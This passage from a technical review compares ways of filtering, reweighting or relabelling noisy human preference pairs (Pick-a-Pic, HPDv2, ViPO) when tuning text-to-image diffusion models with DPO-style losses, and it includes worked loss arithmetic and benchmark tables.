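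However, it lost to the released Diffusion-DPO model on the CLIP score in about three out of five comparisons, and narrowly lost to the untuned SD1.5 as well. The CLIP score rose steadily as the researchers added more examples. They attribute this to SD1.5 sharing its text encoder with CLIP, because a model tuned on few examples drifts away from CLIP's original training data. A simpler possibility is that 500 attractive images cover too few subjects to keep the model good at following prompts. Either way, a model trained on very little data can score much better on preference metrics while getting slightly worse at matching the text.

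This experiment also doesn't really test how many preference labels can be discarded, because it ignores them all and selects images by their HPSv2 scores. It shows that a few excellent images can improve SD1.5 a lot, which is plausible because many images in the dataset were better than SD1.5's own. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic winners improved SD1.5, but that any amount of it made SDXL worse, because SDXL was already better than the models that had generated those images.

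### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Kept | Share (%) | Model | Main result | Matched to the full-data run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 5,000 pairs | 0.6 | SD1.5 | Higher on all three scores | No, different learning rate and batch size |
| Yang and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 5,000 pairs | 0.6 | SDXL | People preferred it, 54.8% to 37.0% | No, released checkpoint |
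| Yang and colleagues, HPDv2 | 5,000 pairs | 0.8 | SDXL | Higher HPSv2, slightly lower PickScore | No, far fewer updates |
| Singh and colleagues | About 50,000 pairs | 5.3 | SD1.5, SDXL | Better scores and appearance | Unclear |
| Jang and colleagues | Conflict-free pairs | 18 | SD1.5 | Average win rate of 78.7%, against 66.7% for random pairs | No full-data run, but equal-sized random subset |
| Semi-DPO, first stage | 173,007 pairs | 20 | SD1.5 | ImageReward of 0.569, against 0.339 | Unclear |
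| Kim and colleagues | 10,000 synthetic pairs | 5 | SD1.4 | Higher GenEval than the untuned model | Probably, same number of updates |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 images | 0.05 | SD1.5 | Higher on three scores, lower on CLIP score | No, different method |

All the experiments showed that most of Pick-a-Pic is unnecessary for reaching the quality of standard Diffusion-DPO, at least on these models. The shares of data discarded aren't comparable, because each experiment changed something besides the amount of data. No experiment combined fixed training settings, equal tuning of the filtered and full-data runs, and human evaluation.

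### Newer models and newer images

Yang and colleagues tested only SD1.5 and SDXL, and most of the images in Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 come from models of that generation or earlier. These images are no longer good enough for newer models, which gives developers of those models another reason to discard data.

*Linear-DPO* starts from Human Preference Dataset v3 (HPDv3), which has 1.17 million comparisons but inherits many old images from HPDv2. For flow-matching models, it keeps only comparisons in which each image is either real or made by one of four more recent generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That leaves 210,008 comparisons, or 18 per cent. The stated reason is that older, lower-quality images may degrade a more capable model. This filter ignores the score gap. A margin filter alone would keep a pair of old images with a wide gap and a reliable label, even if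 neither image was good enough for a strong model to learn from.

Other methods build new pairs. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) takes 25,096 real images from HPDv3 and keeps the 10,475 most colourful. It then damages part of each image by repainting it with SD1.5, and labels the original the winner. Dropping pairs whose PickScore gap is too small leaves 4,041, and the 512 with the highest-scoring originals form the training set. This process takes about 52 GPU-hours on a consumer RTX 3090. That is little compute compared with training on a full dataset, but with sets this small, preparing the data can easily take longer than the training.

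The number of pairs needed also depends on how much the developer wants to change. *Di3PO* (2026) aims to fix one weakness, text rendering, and uses only 300 generated pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 checks that both images in a pair have the same background and differ slightly in their text. Since the rest of the image stays the same, nearly everything the model learns from a pair concerns the text. Pick-a-Pic pairs usually differ in many ways, so a model needs more of them to learn which differences mattered.

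Datasets for general improvement tend to be larger. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) tunes Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX on new images, and filters the prompts instead of existing pairs. It removes offensive prompts and near-duplicates, sorts the rest into 100 clusters and takes 200 from each, for a total of 20,000. Taking the same number from each cluster keeps similar prompts from crowding the set, which FiFA's limit of five pairs per prompt can't do. An updated version of HPSv2 then compares the images.

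Kim and colleagues used 25,000 of their synthetic pairs to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion parameters. Fifty updates raised its GenEval score from 0.717 to 0.744, with the biggest improvements in matching colours to objects and in placing objects correctly. So a modest dataset can still improve a much larger model. But they didn't tune this model on more pairs, and the data had no noisy human labels to filter out, so the result doesn't show how much of a human-labelled dataset could be discarded when tuning such a model.

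## Reweighting or relabelling noisy pairs instead of discarding them

A filter gives each preference pair a weight of one or zero, so training loses whatever was useful in the discarded pairs. Semi-DPO recovers some of it by giving those pairs pseudo-labels. Other methods keep every pair and either change the loss to reduce the influence of doubtful labels or replace the labels. These methods are alternatives to filtering, but several also work on filtered data.

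### Softening the label

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, assumes that every label has a small chance ε of being wrong. It mixes the loss for the label with the loss for the opposite label:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log p − ε · log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability, according to the model's implicit rewards, that the labelled winner is preferred. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of p is p − (1 − ε), so training stops widening the reward gap between the two images when p reaches 1 − ε. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point because its target for p is 1.

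If ε is the same for every pair, the loss treats doubtful and sound labels alike. In the earlier example, ordinary DPO weighted the correct label 0.27 and the wrong one 0.73. Setting ε to 0.1 lowers both weights by 0.1, to 0.17 and 0.63, so the wrong label outweighs the correct one by 3.7 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. Conservative DPO limits the model's confidence in any label, but it doesn't shift influence from wrong labels to correct ones.

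Yang and colleagues tried using a proxy reward model's scores to set the mixture for each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, which replaces 1 − ε as the target. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the labelled winner at the start of training and when p has reached 0.73. The score gaps are signed and in PickScore points.

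| Loss | Target for p | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, any pair | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1, any pair | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Mixture from scores, gap of +2 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.15 |
| Mixture from scores, gap of +0.2 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Mixture from scores, gap of −2.2 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

At the start of training, the near-tie has about an eighth of the influence of the pair with a 2-point gap, so this loss works like a gentle margin filter. In the last row, the scores contradict the label and the loss favours the labelled loser, which amounts to relabelling the pair. With signed gaps, swapping the winner and loser wouldn't change the loss, so the human label has no effect and PickScore's mistakes go straight into the training data.

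Filtering still helped under this loss, the same modified loss used in the earlier comparison of FiFA with selecting pairs by wide margins alone. This is plausible because softer labels can reduce the influence of near-ties on training, but they can't fix a garbled prompt or make a repetitive set of prompts more varied.

### Poly-DPO

Poly-DPO, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the ViPO dataset, needs no outside scores. It adds one term to the Diffusion-DPO loss:

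loss = −log p + α · (1 − p)

(This α has nothing to do with FiFA's weight on the prompt score.) The gradient with respect to the logit then has the size

(1 − p) · (1 + α · p)

where 1 − p is the weight under ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues recommend a positive α for noisy data, a negative α for data that is too easy, and zero for clean and balanced data. They tried ten values between −1 and 10 on Pick-a-Pic v2, and 8 worked best.

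They say that a positive α gives more weight to pairs with p near 0.5 and less to pairs with p near 0 or 1, but this description differs somewhat from the formula.

| p | Weight under DPO | Weight with α = 8 | Increase | Relative to a pair at p = 0.5, DPO | Relative to a pair at p = 0.5, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.8 times | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 2.38 | 3.4 times | 1.40 | 0.95 |
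| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.0 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.98 | 6.6 times | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 times | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Every pair gains weight, but pairs that the model already ranks as labelled gain proportionally the most, so pairs it ranks the opposite way lose influence relative to the rest. This relative change matters more than the overall increase, which optimisers such as Adam largely cancel. In the worked example, the wrong label outweighs the correct one by only 1.25 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under ordinary DPO.

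This helps when the label is wrong, but Poly-DPO also reduces the relative influence of hard pairs that are labelled correctly.

SD1.5 scored 42.34 on GenEval before tuning, 43.00 with Diffusion-DPO and 49.87 with Poly-DPO. SDXL scored 55.63 before tuning, 58.02 with Diffusion-DPO and 60.34 with Poly-DPO. Both models got much better at giving each object its own colour or other attribute, with SD1.5's score rising from 3.75 to 14.00 and SDXL's from 18.50 to 31.00. SD1.5's counting score rose from 38.75 to 51.25, but SDXL's fell from 49.06 to 46.25.

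Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO models for this comparison, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gain. But when they trained SD1.5 with both losses themselves, Poly-DPO still reached higher scores. It also converged in 4,500 updates, compared with about 8,000 for Diffusion-DPO.

### Cleaner data and more of it

On ViPO-Image-1M, the best α was about zero, and values from −1 to 1 worked about equally well. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary DPO is enough when the data is good and suggest using the best α as a measure of a dataset's quality.

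That measure should be interpreted carefully because the experiments differed in more than their data. Before preference training on ViPO, the models went through ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images. A model that already produces images like the winners may need a different α, regardless of how reliable the labels are.

The next table gives GenEval scores (from 0 to 1) after each stage of training on ViPO. Since α was zero, the last stage was ordinary preference optimisation.

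| Model | Before tuning | Fine-tuned on winners | Then trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the winning images alone produced most of the gain for the two newer models. The pairs mattered more for drawing text. FLUX.1-dev's word accuracy on a text-rendering benchmark fell from 0.488 to 0.213 after fine-tuning on winners, then rose to 0.686 after training on pairs.

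Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO stops improving as a noisy dataset grows, but that more data helps when the pairs are clean. Their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium support the claim about clean pairs. They fine-tuned the model the same way each time, then trained it on either one of ViPO's five categories, with 200,000 pairs, or all million pairs. The GenEval score was 0.79 to 0.81 with one category and 0.83 with all five. GPT-4o judged human anatomy to be correct in 80.2 to 83.0 per cent of images with one category and 85.3 per cent with all five.

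The full set is also more varied than any one category, so its size may not be the only reason. On a test of how well images match detailed prompts, training on the 200,000 pairs from the matching category gave a slightly higher score than training on the full million (88.55 against 87.71).

### Changing the divergence

In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's noise sensitivity to its objective. They show that existing DPO objectives are equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from a target distribution. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalises different mistakes.

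Suppose the labels imply that 90 per cent of images should be in style A and 10 per cent in style B, and that B's share comes entirely from wrong labels. The table shows the penalty for the model as its share of style B images falls to zero.

| Model's share for style B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The forward penalty grows without limit as B's share approaches zero, so the model has to keep producing some images in that style. The reverse penalty never exceeds 0.11, so it does little to stop the model from concentrating on A. The α-divergence family includes both measures as limiting cases, and α controls the balance between them.

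α-DPO uses this family to favour the main preferences in the data and limit the influence of outliers. During training, it adjusts α to the preferences it observes. The α-DPO team tested it on synthetic and real-world data and report that it consistently outperformed existing baselines.

The same arithmetic applies if one user in ten really wants style B. The abstract of *α-DPO* counts both mislabelled pairs and "individual preference pairs" as noise, so the method is meant to reduce the influence of unusual tastes as well as mistakes.

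### Errors or minority tastes?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give an example of a label that is unusual but not clearly wrong. A Pick-a-Pic prompt describes a fantasy illustration of a human girl who used to be a cat, and the label favours the image on the right. When the researchers asked 25 people, 18 preferred the left image and seven the right.

If training used all 25 judgements with equal weight, the target in ordinary DPO would be a 72 per cent chance that the left image wins. Halving the weight of the seven minority judgements would raise the target to 84 per cent, and dropping them would raise it to 100 per cent. Either change would be an improvement if the seven people had clicked on the wrong image by mistake. If they meant their choices, the model would learn that people agree more than they do. With only one judgement per pair, it is impossible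 to tell which is true.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the weight of both kinds of label with a single measure. It compares the model in training with a running average of its earlier weights, and calculates two numbers for each pair:

- c is one minus the average p, so it is high when the two versions contradict the label.
- s is the variance of their implicit reward gaps, so it is high when the two versions disagree with each other.

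The measure is u = c · s, and the pair's weight in the loss is 1 / (1 + k · u), with k set to 10 for SD1.5 and 1 for SDXL. Adaptive-DPO also sets a wider target reward gap for pairs with a low u, but removing this lowered SD1.5's ImageReward score only from 0.43 to 0.41.

Because c is multiplied by s, the measure greatly reduces the weight of an obvious mistake only if the two versions differ in how strongly they reject it. For example, with k at 10 and invented values for c and s, an ambiguous pair with c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 has its weight reduced to 0.50, while an obvious mistake that both versions firmly reject, with c = 0.9 and s = 0.01, keeps a weight of 0.92.

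It does seem to find errors on average. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2, the share of flipped pairs rose with u. They also trained SD1.5 on data with different shares of flipped labels, and these are the ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. The untuned model scored −0.15.

| Labels flipped (%) | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
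| 0 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30 | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO did better with 30 per cent of the labels flipped than Diffusion-DPO did with the original labels. Its advantage was smaller for SDXL. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with no labels flipped, SDXL scored 0.95 with Adaptive-DPO, 0.86 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.90 with Robust-DPO, which corrects the loss using an assumed rate of wrong labels.

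Random flips resemble mistakes much more than tastes, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to minority preferences. The results on the original labels don't show this either, because reward models learn mostly from majority choices, and their scores are likely to rise whether Adaptive-DPO downweights mistakes or unusual tastes. Asking the same person to judge a pair twice would be more informative, because people would rarely repeat a mistake but would usually repeat a choice that reflects their taste.

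Filters that favour agreement with reward models suppress minority tastes more than down-weighting does, because they remove unusual labels completely instead of leaving them some influence.

### Replacing the labels

A developer can also keep the images and replace the human labels. In the original Diffusion-DPO paper, Wallace and colleagues trained a variant on AI feedback and reported performance comparable to training on human preferences. An and colleagues take all their preferences from AI models and use the Diffusion-DPO loss unchanged, because the only data it requires are the prompt, the two images and which image was preferred.

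Zhang and colleagues relabelled each pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 using five votes, one from the original human label and one each from PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and the aesthetic score. Diffusion-DPO on the new labels raised SD1.5's ImageReward score on the validation prompts from 0.16 to 0.32, compared with 0.43 for Adaptive-DPO on the original labels. On HPDv2 prompts, the two methods' PickScores were almost the same, at 21.80 and 21.84. Zhang and colleagues also used the voting models for evaluation, which should have favoured relabelling, so Adaptive-DPO's lead is fairly convincing.

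Automatic labels can also be systematically wrong. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* examines Pick-a-Pic pairs in which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL favours a consistent style and gives too little weight to photorealism. More labels from the same model would only repeat this bias.

The paper's method, DeDPO, corrects it with a small set of human labels. It trains on the model's labels for all pairs. For the pairs that people have also labelled, it adds the loss for the human label and subtracts the loss for the model's label. This is the same as training on the target

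target = m + (n / h) · (z − m)

where m is the model's label, z is the human label, n is the total number of pairs and h is the number with human labels. Labels are 1 for one image and 0 for the other.

With human labels for 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, n/h is 4. If the model and the person agree, the target is their shared label. If the model's label is 0 and the person's is 1, the target is 4. At the start of training, p is 0.5, so this pair's gradient is scaled by 3.5, seven times the usual 0.5.

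To see why this removes the bias, suppose the model mislabels 1,000 of the 5,000 pairs and people have correctly labelled a random quarter of them.

1. The 750 mislabelled pairs without a human label push the wrong way, with a total strength of 750 × 0.5 = 375.
2. The 250 with a human label push the right way, with a total strength of 250 × 3.5 = 875.
3. The net push is 500 in the right direction, exactly what 1,000 correct labels would give.

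(In practice, half of each batch comes from the human-labelled pairs, so the factor is 2 instead of 4. The average push is the same.)

The correction works best when the errors follow a pattern, because the model being trained can then apply what it learns from the corrected pairs to similar ones. It also assumes the human labels are correct, so if the person was wrong and Qwen2.5-VL was right, the wrong label gets the extra weight. It therefore helps to filter the pairs first, which the paper does with PickScore.

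The table shows PartiPrompts results for models trained on either 5,000 filtered pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 or only the human-labelled quarter of those pairs. HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2.

| Labels and loss | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL, DPO | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
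| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL, DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

DeDPO roughly matched training on all 5,000 human labels while using a quarter of them. Human raters saw a smaller difference between the methods. They preferred DeDPO to the simple mixture of labels 54.1 per cent of the time overall and 57.3 per cent of the time for visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0 per cent of the time. These percentages exclude ties.

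The gains were smaller on HPDv2, where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with about 93 per cent of the human labels, compared with 83 per cent on the Pick-a-Pic pairs. DeDPO also reached a higher PickScore than conservative DPO on the same mixture of labels, probably because conservative DPO treats label errors as random, with a single rate ε, while Qwen2.5-VL's errors tend to favour one kind of image.

### DeDPO with and without a filter

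*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* repeats the main experiment on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. DeDPO still beat the simple mixture, so its advantage doesn't depend on the filter, though the filter also affected the results.

| Model and loss | PickScore, random pairs | PickScore, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, DPO on 5,000 human labels | 21.75 | 21.88 |
| SD1.5, DeDPO | 21.75 | 21.91 |
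| PixArt-Σ, DPO on 5,000 human labels | 22.67 | 22.75 |
| PixArt-Σ, DeDPO | 22.58 | 22.72 |

PixArt-Σ is a text-to-image model with a different network design, here generating images 512 pixels wide. Filtering helped in all four cases, and helped DeDPO slightly more than DPO. As before, though, PickScore both selected the pairs and measured the result.

Lower-ranked pairs also limited how far the method could scale. The researchers kept the 1,250 human labels fixed and added pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, in order of PickScore ranking. The simple mixture did best with 8,800 such pairs. DeDPO kept improving slightly up to 38,800, then got somewhat worse at 98,800. Even ordinary DPO with human labels got worse as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs. Correcting the labels therefore lets a developer use more of the data, but probably not all of it.

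### Cost, and comparisons with filtering

Most of these methods keep more information than a filter but use computing time on every pair, including those with almost no weight. Poly-DPO's SD1.5 run made 4,500 updates with batches of 512, so it processed 2.3 million pairs, counting repeats. FiFA's run processed 128,000, about an eighteenth as many. Adaptive-DPO needs more computation per pair because a second version of the model also processes both images. By the earlier rule of thumb, this raises the total from about eight forward passes per pair to ten.

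Curriculum-DPO++ keeps the pairs but orders them from easy to hard, much like the margin-based curriculum that Yang and colleagues suggest. If a developer stops the run early, this ordering also acts as a filter, because the model never sees the hardest pairs.

Few studies compare these methods directly with filtering. Neither Li and colleagues' tests of Poly-DPO nor Zhang and colleagues' tests of Adaptive-DPO include a baseline that discards pairs. Zhang and colleagues call their majority vote "re-filtering", but it only changes labels. Yang and colleagues tested filtering together with the score-based mixture, and the DeDPO experiments combine a filter with a corrected loss. Jang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. In their experiment with equal-sized subsets, their loss for separate qualities did almost as well on conflicting pairs as ordinary DPO did on conflict-free ones.

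Poly-DPO and Semi-DPO can also be roughly compared. On HPDv2 prompts, the scores that Li and colleagues report for untuned SD1.5 and Diffusion-DPO almost match those in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, so the test conditions were probably the same.

| SD1.5 trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 | ImageReward | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.34 | 21.31 | 43.00 |
| Diffusion-DPO loss, consensus-filtered pairs | 0.57 | 21.49 | not given |
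| Poly-DPO, all pairs | 0.72 | 21.87 | 49.87 |
| Semi-DPO, filtered pairs and pseudo-labels | 0.82 | 21.95 | 47.31 |

Poly-DPO, which reweights all the pairs, did better than consensus filtering alone. Semi-DPO, which filters by consensus and then relabels pairs, had the highest ImageReward and PickScore, but it used both scores to choose its clean pairs, which probably helped. Poly-DPO scored 2.56 points higher on GenEval, which Semi-DPO did not use to choose pairs.
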